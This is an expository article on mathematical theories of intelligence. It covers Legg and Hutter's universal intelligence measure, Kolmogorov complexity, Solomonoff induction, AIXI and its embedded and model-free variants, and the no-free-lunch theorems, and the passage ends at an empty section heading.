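# Mathematical Theories of Intelligence: The Space of Possible Minds, Its Dimensions and Its Limits

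## What a general theory of intelligence has to explain

A mathematical theory of intelligence is an attempt to define intelligence exactly, in terms that apply to any system that might have it. Psychologists have given people intelligence tests since 1905, when Alfred Binet assembled thirty short tasks for children with learning problems. Biologists have developed other tests for animals. Some mathematicians and computer scientists ask whether a single theory could describe and compare a human, an octopus, a chess program and a mind nobody has built.

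Part of the motive for a general theory of intelligence is to stop treating the human mind as the centre of things. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call this a Copernican view. Astronomers made great progress after they stopped placing the Earth at the centre of the universe and began to treat it as one planet among countless others, subject to the same laws. Klowden and Tao suggest doing the same for minds. Human and artificial intelligence would belong in one category, with many differences between them, and nobody would need to argue over which is central.

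People once treated skill at chess as a good measure of intelligence, but they largely stopped when engines began to beat masters by mechanically searching through moves. Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Terence Tao*, that our sense of which tasks require intelligence now needs a good deal of reordering.

This is a philosophical stance, which Klowden and Tao offer as one possibility among several. Copernicus had a model that astronomers could use to calculate where Mars would be on a given night. The Copernican view of minds has no comparable model. It puts humans and machines in one category but leaves open how far apart they are and how to measure the distance.

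### What the definitions share

A theory of intelligence has to start from how people already use the word. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers about seventy attempts to define it, 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and other collective sources, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The definitions vary widely. The psychologist Edwin Boring held that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Herbert Woodrow called it the capacity to acquire capacity, and by that definition a child who learns quickly might be more intelligent than a knowledgeable adult who has stopped learning.

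Legg and Hutter nevertheless found three recurring ideas. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent interacting with an environment, it is related to success at some goal, and it shows in how well the agent copes when goals and environments change. They combined these ideas in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They left out learning and understanding because they considered these to be among the means by which an agent succeeds. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), a longer paper, turns the sentence into a formula that adds up an agent's rewards over all the environments a program could describe, giving simple ones more weight.

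The agreement is real, but the choice of definitions makes it look a little stronger than it is. In the longer paper, Legg and Hutter drew the sentence from ten definitions that, in their view, already took a similar perspective. Other definitions differ. The AI researcher Pei Wang, for instance, defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, so a machine with unlimited computing power would not qualify however well it did. Legg and Hutter find that odd because, they say, nobody would think a rat with human abilities was more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

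A survey cannot settle a dispute like this one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, adopts the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's way of judging such proposals. Carnap thought that a definition of this kind can be more or less satisfactory, but that there is no clear-cut right answer. It should be close to ordinary usage, exact, simple, and fruitful, meaning that scientists can use it to state general laws. Some closeness to ordinary usage can be given up for the sake of the other three. People once counted whales as fish, and zoologists did better with a narrower concept that excluded them. A theory of intelligence might likewise exclude something that everyone now calls clever, if it is exact, simple, and fruitful enough to make up for the departure from ordinary usage.

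### What a theory should deliver

IQ is a poor starting point for a universal scale because it measures people relative to other people. The original quotient divided a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old scored 120. Modern testers have dropped mental age and fit the results to a bell curve with a mean of 100, but the score is still relative. Legg and Hutter want an absolute measure because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude, and the population of machines changes with every advance in technology.

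The human standard is hard to remove entirely from a theory of intelligence. Every comparison of minds brings in some baseline, as Abbas, Alharthi and colleagues point out in *Mathematics of Intelligences*, a white paper from the autumn 2024 research programme at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles. A box-opening task for primates requires nimble hands, so a dolphin cannot do it. Researchers give more weight to analogy and causal inference, at which humans do well, than to spatial memory or smell. A purely biological standard does not solve the problem. If success were measured by number of offspring, Legg and Hutter remark, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

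A general theory of intelligence has to cover any agent, whatever its senses, body or hardware, and still be recognisably about intelligence. It should also provide a way to compare agents. It might rank them all on one scale, or map how similar they are without necessarily ranking them.

A theory of intelligence should also lead to a test that people can run. Legg and Hutter include this among twelve desirable properties, and concede that their own formula falls short on it because nobody can compute the formula exactly. They defend their choice by comparison with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passes them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to define a concept cleanly and accept that tests for it will be imperfect. That seems right, but without at least an approximate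 test, nobody could discover that the definition was poor.

The participants in the Los Angeles programme thought their field was some way from such a theory. Researchers on animals, brains, groups and machines each have sophisticated models, but Abbas and colleagues report that they lack a common framework and a shared mathematical language. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system: the problem it solves, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that carries out the procedure. A psychologist might propose that people revise their beliefs by the laws of probability, and a computer scientist might then offer a sampling method that approximates this, which neurons may or may not be able to run. Researchers reason this way all the time, but nobody has a formal account of how an explanation at one level limits the explanations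 at another. Minds also differ in their limits on computation, memory and time. A scrub jay, for example, can remember where it hid hundreds of nuts, while a human would need a list. There is no full theory of how such limits shape what a particular mind can do.

Abbas and colleagues do not claim that a single framework will fit every intelligence. They also admit that they relied heavily on the idea of intelligence as problem-solving, which explains little about how a system comes to set its own problems. In *Without a theory of intelligence*, the technology writer Kelly (2026) raises a worse possibility, that intelligence, like life, is too messy for any formula and there is no general theory to find.

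### Agents, environments and rewards

Legg and Hutter start from a simple model used in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is whatever responds to those actions with further observations and a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing its next action, given everything that has happened so far. The model uses reward because one cannot explain a task to a dog, let alone to an arbitrary machine. One can only reward it for getting things right and let it learn which actions bring reward. Different goals can then be represented as different environments, each of which rewards something different.

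Their example is the Two Coins Game. In each round the environment tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the agent guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. If the agent is right, it gets both coins, a reward of $1. Otherwise it gets nothing. The guess is the action, and how the coins land is the observation. If the coins are fair, the chance of one head is a half, and the chances of no heads and of two heads are a quarter each. An agent that always guesses 1 therefore earns an average of 50 cents a round, and one that always guesses 2 earns 25 cents.

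If each coin instead lands heads with probability 0.8, two heads come up 64% of the time and one head only 32%. Always guessing one head, the best policy with fair coins, now earns half as much as always guessing two. Guessing two becomes the better policy once the chance of heads passes two-thirds. An agent that keeps count and guesses whichever result has come up most often will do well with either pair of coins. With fair coins it does slightly worse than always guessing one head, because an early run of luck can mislead it for a while.

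Formally, the interaction is a history of observations, rewards and actions, written o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…. The agent is a function that takes the history so far and assigns a probability to each possible next action. The environment is a function that does the same for the next observation and reward. Neither function refers to neurons or silicon, so the framework can cover both the octopus and minds that have not been built. It also means that a gigantic look-up table with a good answer for every history would count as highly intelligent, a consequence that some philosophers dislike but Legg and Hutter accept.

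### Programs, complexity and Occam's razor

The theory has to limit which environments it includes, because many conceivable ones have no finite description and no computer could run a test in them. Legg and Hutter include those that are computable, meaning that some computer program can work out the probabilities, however slowly. Because only the probabilities have to be computable, an environment can still involve chance. For example, no program can print the results of a typical endless series of coin tosses, but a very short one can give each result a probability of one half.

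Some computable things are simpler than others, and Kolmogorov complexity makes the difference exact. The Kolmogorov complexity of a binary string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. A string of a trillion zeros has a tiny complexity compared with its length, because the program needs only a loop, an instruction to print 0 and the number one trillion, which fits into 40 bits. But if a string records a thousand coin tosses as 1s and 0s, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can produce it. This is because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

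Program length depends on the programming language or, strictly, on the reference machine, which is the universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program) used to measure it. Changing the machine has a limited effect. If a 500-bit program lets the new machine imitate the old one, no string's complexity can rise by more than 500 bits. That increase would be negligible for a string with a complexity of a million bits, but it could be far larger than the original complexity of a 20-bit one. Kolmogorov complexity is also not computable. One can search for short programs that produce a string, but some candidates never stop running, and there is no general method for identifying them.

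Simplicity matters to intelligence because observations alone never determine what comes next. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the expression 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k from 1 to 4, and its fifth value is 58. Other expressions of the same type can produce any fifth number. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, favours 10, and Kolmogorov complexity makes the principle precise by defining the simplest hypothesis as the one with the shortest program.

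Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. A player gets the note by answering yes and loses it by answering no. By the thirteenth round any sensible player is answering yes every time, but in that round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might answer no and survive. Yes was still the intelligent answer on the evidence, so a fair measure has to average an agent's performance over many environments, where good reasoning usually succeeds.

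### Scales, orders and bounds

Saying that one agent is more intelligent than another is already a kind of measurement. Chen, again following Carnap, separates concepts that classify things from those that compare them and those that assign them numbers. People can read more into numbers than is there. Suppose three agents finish a contest in order, and somebody scores them 1, 2 and 3, from last place to first. Scores of 1, 2 and 50 would record the same order, so the sizes of the gaps carry no information. A scale that records only order is called an ordinal scale.

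Temperature in degrees is an interval scale, so differences between readings can be compared. The step from 20 to 40 °C is twice the step from 10 to 20 °C, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where 10, 20 and 40 °C become 50, 68 and 104 °F. Ratios of the readings change, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. Calling a machine "twice as intelligent" as a person would therefore require a scale with a true zero as well as meaningful differences. IQ points look evenly spaced because testers fit the results to a bell curve.

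Sometimes even the ranking of agents is incomplete. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round and then keeps earning it, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a round. After 100 rounds the steady agent has about 90 and the explorer 36. After 1,000 rounds they have about 900 and 936. A third agent that earned 0.1 a round throughout would have 10 and 100. If "better" means ahead at both points, the steady agent and the explorer are both better than the third agent, but neither is better than the other. This ranking is a partial order. To get a total order, which ranks every pair, someone has to decide how much each point counts.

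A theory also has to distinguish an upper bound on intelligence from a maximum. An upper bound is a level that no agent exceeds, and a maximum is an upper bound that some agent reaches. In the Two Coins Game, a round never pays more than $1, so $1 is an upper bound on average earnings. With fair coins, though, the maximum expected earnings are 50 cents a round, which an agent can reach by always guessing 1. Other games have an upper bound but no maximum. Suppose an agent names a positive whole number n and earns 1 − 1/n. Naming 10 earns 0.9 and naming 100 earns 0.99. A larger number always earns more, but no number earns 1. Proving that intelligence has an upper bound would therefore not prove that a most intelligent mind is possible.

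## Universal intelligence: performance across all computable environments

Legg and Hutter's formula expresses "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" as a number. It requires a way to score an agent in a single environment and a way to add up its scores across infinitely many environments.

### Value in one environment

An agent's total expected reward doesn't work as a score if an environment gives rewards forever, because an agent that earns $1 a round and one that earns 50 cents a round both end up with an infinite total. The usual remedy is to discount future rewards, multiplying a reward i rounds away by γⁱ, where γ is between 0 and 1. Legg and Hutter try γ = 0.95. A reward of 0.7 then counts as about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away, so an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 rounds ahead. Raising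 γ extends this horizon, but for any horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead, for example, is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Discounting would also give a different definition of intelligence for every value of γ, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition.

Their solution is to restrict the environments. They admit only those whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of an agent π in an environment μ is then its expected total reward, with no discounting:

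V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) ≤ 1

Here rᵢ is the reward in round i, and E is the average over all possible interactions, weighted by probability.

The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it can pay $1 in every round. It would qualify if a correct guess earned 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, always guessing one head would then have a value of 0.5. But half of the available reward would depend on the first guess, before any agent could have learned whether the coins are biased. Other environments spread their rewards over millions of rounds, but none can keep giving the same positive reward forever.

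### Adding up the environments

The sum covers only computable environments. Most others are infinitely complex, with little structure for an agent to learn. Computable environments form an infinite list, μ₁, μ₂, μ₃ and so on. They cannot all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity.

Legg and Hutter give each environment μ the weight 2 to the power −K(μ), where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each additional bit halves the weight. The weight equals the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The reference machine accepts no program that is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1. This weighting is a universal prior, since it gives every computable environment some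 weight and simpler ones more.

An environment's complexity is different from its difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an environment with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Describing this environment takes a long program, but an agent that does nothing still gets a perfect score. They weight environments by complexity because they want to favour agents that use Occam's razor, which ranks explanations of the world by simplicity, regardless of how hard it is to get reward there.

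The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is the weighted sum of its values:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E

E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward is at most 1, and is different from the E that marked an average. The agent is π, its "ability to achieve goals" is V, and the "wide range of environments" is the sum over E.

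Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist performs perfectly in the first and earns no reward in the others, while a generalist does fairly well in all three.

| Environment | Weight | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Universal intelligence | | 0.25 | about 0.278 |

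The generalist's score is 0.15 + 0.1 + 0.028 = 0.278. It wins narrowly, and would lose if its value in the simplest environment fell below about 0.49. A specialist in the 5-bit environment would score only 0.031. The formula therefore rewards competence in simple environments at least as much as breadth.

### Ranking simple agents

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but Legg and Hutter argue that it ranks some simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest, leaving aside agents that try to fail. A basic learner ranks above it. This learner keeps a table of how much reward has followed each action after each observation, and it takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise.

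The basic learner misses some easy patterns. In one environment, the agent is rewarded whenever its action differs from its previous one, so it only needs to alternate between up and down. The basic learner cannot discover this because its table doesn't record its previous action. A third agent can discover it because its table covers the last two rounds.

Both of these learners consider only the next reward, so they do poorly in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4). Climbing gives no reward, but in the next round the agent slides down and receives 16 times the reward for resting in that round. Starting from round 1, resting for two rounds gives a total of 3/64, while climbing and then sliding gives 16/64. A fourth agent, which adds up its estimates of the next two rewards before choosing, learns to climb.

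Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, ranks below even the basic learner. It excels in one fairly complex environment, which carries a tiny weight, and is useless elsewhere. Legg and Hutter do not say where a human would rank. They suspect that people would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised to process information from the human senses, and some learning algorithms might do better.

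These comparisons are informal. Legg and Hutter reason that an agent with a longer memory can adapt to every regularity that one with a shorter memory can, and so should generally score higher. But a longer memory needs a larger table, which takes longer to fill, and because total reward is capped, a slow learner loses a large share of it in environments that give rewards early.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

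The agent with the highest universal intelligence is AIXI, which Hutter devised before he and Legg defined the measure. It combines a prediction method with a planning method.

The method of prediction is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It takes every program whose output begins with the data seen so far and gives each a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. The probability that a given symbol comes next is the share of the total weight that belongs to programs that print it next. Simple explanations therefore get more weight, but complex ones are kept until the data rule them out. Suppose there were only three programs: a 2-bit program that prints 1111…, a 3-bit program that prints 1010…, and a 5-bit program that repeats 1011. The data 1, 0, 1 rule out the first program. The other two have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, so the next symbol is 0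 with a probability of 80% and 1 with a probability of 20%. If it turns out to be 1, only the 5-bit program remains.

It also learns quickly when the true environment is simple. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) restate a standard result that the total prediction loss over an unlimited run is at most proportional to the logarithm of 1 divided by the true environment's initial weight. With weights of 2 to the power −K, that logarithm is K. The limit on total loss is therefore ten times as high for an environment with a 100-bit description as for one with a 10-bit description, but both limits are finite.

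AIXI applies the same idea to environments that respond to actions. At each step it considers every computable environment consistent with the history, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it predicted that history. It then works through all possible sequences of future actions and responses, assuming it will also choose its later actions as well as possible, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

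An agent that plans this way explores without being specifically instructed to. Suppose two environments remain possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Button A gives a reward of 0.05 a round in both. Button B gives nothing in the likelier one and 0.1 in the other. With one round left, A is better, since B yields only 0.02 on average. With ten rounds left, always pressing A yields 0.5. Pressing B once shows the agent which environment it is in, and it can then press the better button for the remaining nine rounds. This yields 1.0 with a probability of 20% and 0.45 with a probability of 80%, or 0.56 on average. In this example, trying B first increases the expected total reward whenever more than four rounds are left.

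AIXI tops the scale almost by construction. An agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is its average reward when environments are weighted by simplicity, and AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this average. Legg and Hutter say they derived Υ from an ordering of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top position is not independent evidence that the measure is right. Hutter also proved a more substantial result, that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. Researchers still place AIXI at the top of the scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, takes Υ as its model of general intelligence and AIXI as the endpoint.

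Nobody can build AIXI, because its weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute. Even with the weights, planning would be infeasible. With two possible actions and two possible responses per round, looking 50 rounds ahead means considering 4⁵⁰ histories, or about 10³⁰. A program can approach some incomputable quantities by repeatedly improving its estimate, although it can't determine when the estimate is right. Exact AIXI may be harder to compute than these quantities, according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025).

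### A version that runs

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) estimated Υ by generating programs at random, running an agent in the environment that each program described, and averaging its rewards. They called this estimate the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They did not need to weight the average explicitly, because short programs turn up more often by chance.

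Legg and Veness used BF as their reference machine. BF is a minimal programming language with eight symbols, to which they added a ninth for random numbers. Nearly any random string of symbols is a valid program, which makes sampling easy. They allowed each program 1,000 steps of computation a round and threw out those that took longer. Rewards ranged from −100 to +100, and they ran every program twice, once with the signs of its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

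The test compared six agents. Random acted at random, and Freq tracked the average reward for each action while ignoring its observations. Q(0) learned the value of each action in each situation, Q(λ) also passed credit back to earlier actions, and HLQ(λ) adjusted its own learning rate as well. MC-AIXI approximated AIXI by learning a limited model of the environment and simulating a sample of possible futures. After 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in that order, from Random with the lowest score to MC-AIXI with the highest.

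Legg and Veness expected this order, and it held when they changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape. On shorter runs every agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI fell in the ranking while the others stayed in the same order. MC-AIXI had the most powerful model but was slow to learn it, and early attempts to fix this failed. So which of these six agents was the most intelligent depended on how long the test lasted. The results also come from a single reference machine, BF, and another choice can change the ranking. Legg and Veness were somewhat reassured that BF was the first and only machine they had tried.

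### Intelligence without reward

Some critics doubt that intelligence requires a goal. One can imagine a brilliant mind that wants nothing, and its brilliance would not raise its Υ score. Legg and Hutter grant that such a mind might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but say its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences.

That is a good reason to include goals in a test, but a less convincing reason to include them in the definition, especially since Legg and Hutter insist elsewhere that a definition need not be a practical test. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) instead proposes to measure the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying any goals.

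A related worry is where the reward comes from, since the physical universe does not supply one. In people, something inside the body produces pain when a hand is burnt. But Legg and Hutter observe that if an agent fully controlled its own reward, a perfect agent could give itself the maximum forever, much as a person might take drugs. They think a more accurate model would have three parts: an agent, an environment, and a separate goal system that interprets the environment and issues rewards. For convenience, they treat the goal system as part of the environment.

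### The weight of simple environments

An environment's weight halves with every bit needed to describe it, so a 20-bit environment has a weight of less than one in a million. If chess took 500 bits to describe, perfect play could add at most 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ to an agent's score, and a trivial improvement in some 10-bit game would add more. Many activities that people consider intelligent take far more than 500 bits to describe.

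A partial reply is that there are far more long programs than short ones, so complex environments can matter collectively even though each one is negligible. Legg and Veness checked this by generating 200,000 BF programs. Almost 40% had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more. Programs with fewer than five symbols did nothing very interesting, while many with around 30 looked incomprehensible to them.

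This makes the problem less serious than it appears from the raw weights. However, Legg and Veness had first discarded programs that did not contain both an instruction to read the agent's action and one to write a result, which removed many of the shortest programs. And an environment that looks incomprehensible may not require anything like chess or mathematics. An agent can get a high score from many small, abstract puzzles without being good at any activity people care about.

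### Is the world simple?

The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, support judging agents across many environments but reject using Occam's razor to weight them. They say they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They argue that science finds both simplicity and complexity, as when particles combine into planets and cells into animals. They also think the word "simplicity" is too vague for such an important role. Machine learning researchers do have arguments for preferring simple models, but these concern the computation required and how well a model generalises, and do not assume that the truth is simple.

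Kolmogorov complexity defines simplicity precisely, at least once someone has picked a reference machine, so the charge of vagueness no longer applies. Dominitz and Manski also object to choosing one hypothesis when several fit the evidence, which Solomonoff induction does not do. The claim about likelihood is harder to answer. Any weighting of an infinite list must give very little weight to almost all of its items, so some bias towards the front of the list is unavoidable, but this does not justify favouring simpler hypotheses in particular.

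The choice of prior matters more for measuring intelligence than for prediction. In prediction, a poor prior does limited damage, because evidence corrects it and the total loss is finite. Nothing corrects the weights in Υ, so if they are wrong, the score is wrong too. But without weights, the specialist and the generalist in the table could not be ranked, since each does better than the other in some environments. Standard decision theory rules out an action only if another is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Dominitz and Manski stress that there is no single best way to choose among the remaining actions.

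### No charge for thinking

In Legg and Hutter's model, the environment does not change until the agent acts, so a chess program that takes a century over each move scores the same as one that plays identical moves in a second. They argue that a limit on computing resources in the definition of intelligence would be either superfluous, because every real agent has one anyway, or wrong, because a new, vastly more powerful kind of computer would not make the machines running on it any less intelligent. Their measure does account for how efficiently an agent learns, since an agent that needs less experience to learn collects more reward.

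The reply works if Υ is meant to describe what an agent achieves, but it is less helpful for comparing agents that have to act within a time limit. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts running time, such as one proposed by Leonid Levin, but this would count the time needed to run the environment and not the time the agent spends thinking. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) departs further from the original definition, replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks, each weighted by difficulty, and scoring an algorithm together with the hardware it runs on. This score can be calculated, but someone has to choose the tasks.

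### An agent outside its world

AIXI treats its environment as separate from itself. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe the game is running their brain. Nothing in the environment can damage AIXI or rewrite its policy. Real agents are embedded, meaning that their brains or processors are part of the world and subject to its laws.

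The mathematics of AIXI separates the agent from its environment. AIXI considers only environments that a program can compute or approximate from below, and AIXI itself can be neither computed nor approximated in this way. It therefore never considers a world that contains AIXI. If two AIXIs met, each would face an environment outside the set it considers.

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct repair, an agent called joint AIXI that predicts its own actions and observations together as one long sequence. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter study it in a very simple environment, where the agent presses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of presses, the joint predictor never becomes reliably confident that the reward will match the press, although a person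 would spot the rule almost at once. Hypotheses gain weight by predicting presses as well as rewards, so one that is wrong about rewards can keep its weight by predicting presses well. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because it does not predict its own actions.

They also prove that the joint predictor eventually learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever the agent does, if the universal distribution is rescaled so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1. Without rescaling, the distribution leaves some probability unassigned because some programs stop producing output. Whether a similar result holds for environments that involve chance is an open question.

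The negative result is limited because it relies on presses that follow no computable pattern and that an adversary has, in effect, picked to make the predictor err. Joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so nobody knows whether it would behave badly in practice.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an approach that uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. An AIXI equipped with one can consider worlds that contain other agents of its own kind. A program can approximate such an oracle by successive guesses, but no one has shown that a program can do the same for exact AIXI. The agent still needs unlimited computing time, however, and it is unclear how it would reason about improving itself.

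Meulemans and colleagues build a broader theory around agents that predict their own actions. These agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include themselves. To learn reliably, such an agent must initially give some probability to the universe it inhabits, a condition known as having a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when agents predict one another. If Alice adds Bob's strategy to the possibilities she considers, her own best strategy may change. Bob then has to add her new strategy, which may change his, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, that can consistently reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

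Predicting oneself also changes what counts as a good decision. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its twin's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting scores higher whatever the twin does. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence of what its twin will do, so it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether cooperating for this reason is rational.

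Occam's razor pushes these agents towards such reasoning. Describing a universe with two copies of an agent takes one program and an instruction to use it twice, whereas two unrelated agents need a program each. The universe with copies therefore has a shorter description and starts with more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under a universal prior of this kind, an agent always begins by believing that its own behaviour carries some information about the rest of the world. These theorems concern idealised agents. They offer a different ideal from AIXI but do not correct Υ, whose environments still exchange only actions, observations and rewards with the agent.

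### A universal agent without a world model

AIXI and its established relatives all model their environment, while many practical learning programs instead learn directly which actions tend to bring reward. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, present AIQI, which they say is the first agent of this second kind proven to perform near-optimally in general environments. AIQI uses the idea behind Solomonoff induction to predict, for each available action, how much reward it will collect over a fixed number of rounds. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally takes one at random.

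The main technical obstacle is delay. If a prediction covers the next 50 rounds, the agent has to wait 50 rounds to check it. AIQI therefore rotates among several predictors, each recording results far enough apart that the earlier ones are already known.

Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's performance eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible, provided that its settings suit the margin and its predictors have a grain of truth. The predictors can meet the second condition by using a reflective oracle. AIQI needs one even when it is the only agent, because its future rewards depend on its own future choices. AIXI cannot have the same guarantee for small margins, because an earlier theorem rules it out for any agent that always acts deterministically. The theorem does not apply to AIQI, which occasionally acts at random.

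AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from somebody else's experience. Suppose it studies the games of a chess player who always follows a strong opening with a blunder. It will learn that the opening leads to defeat, which is true of that player but not of a better one. AIXI would learn the rules of chess from the same games and could work out how to continue properly. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can fail in such cases even when a fully successful strategy exists.

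A world model is therefore not necessary for near-optimal behaviour in the long run. Such behaviour is a weaker achievement than a high score on Υ, which counts every reward from the first round. An agent that wasted its first million rounds and played perfectly afterwards would still score close to zero in an environment that gave most of its reward early.

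## Whether any agent can be intelligent in general

No agent can be good at every conceivable problem, as eight short sequences are enough to show. An agent can be general in the weaker sense of being good at a wide range of the problems that actually arise, but this depends on which problems arise and how much weight each one gets. Legg and Hutter's formula is very sensitive to how the problems are chosen and weighted.

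### Guessing the third bit

Suppose someone writes down three bits, shows a player the first two, and asks for the third. There are eight possible sequences, and a guessing rule must give one answer for each of the four possible openings. The table compares a rule that repeats the second bit with a rule that guesses its opposite.

| First two bits | Possible sequences | Guess by repeating | Guess by switching |
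|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 or 001 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 010 or 011 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 or 101 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 110 or 111 | 1 | 0 |

Each opening begins two sequences, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, so a rule's guess is right for exactly one of them. Each of the 16 possible rules is therefore right about exactly four of the eight sequences. This holds however much memory or computing power the player has, so no player does better, on average across the eight sequences, than someone who guesses by tossing a coin.

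If every sequence of observations is equally likely, seeing a longer one doesn't help an agent predict what comes next. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses the colour of the sky as an example. Under this assumption, after a thousand years of blue skies, green is still as likely as blue tomorrow.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

In the 1990s David Wolpert proved a general version of this result. It concerns supervised learning, in which a program studies examples with their correct labels and then has to label new ones. If every way of labelling the examples is equally likely, all learning algorithms have the same expected accuracy on examples they have not seen. With two labels the accuracy is 50%, and with ten it is 10%. Researchers call this a no-free-lunch theorem, because an algorithm that does better than chance on some problems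 must do worse than chance on others.

Researchers often choose between algorithms by cross-validation, which means testing each one on data held back from its training and keeping the one that does best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that a researcher who kept the one that does worst would do just as well, averaged over all possible problems.

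A similar theorem covers search. On average over all landscapes, a program looking for the lowest point does no better by heading downhill than by heading uphill. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, discuss exactly when this happens. If the landscapes in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms perform equally if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that shuffling the heights of any landscape in the set among its locations gives a landscape that is also in the set. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, neighbouring points in a real landscape usually have similar heights, and shuffling would destroy that pattern.

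Wolpert uses the assumption that all problems are equally likely as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the world. He concludes that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the probabilities of the problems it is given. Knowing only that some problems are more likely than others isn't enough to choose an algorithm. Suppose 000 and 111 have a probability of 30% each and the other six sequences share the remaining 40% equally. Repeating the last bit is then right about 73% of the time and switching about 27%. If 010 and 101 are the likely sequences instead, repeating is right about 27% of the time and switching about 73%. If 000 and 001 are the likely ones, every rule is again right half the time.

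### Structure in real problems

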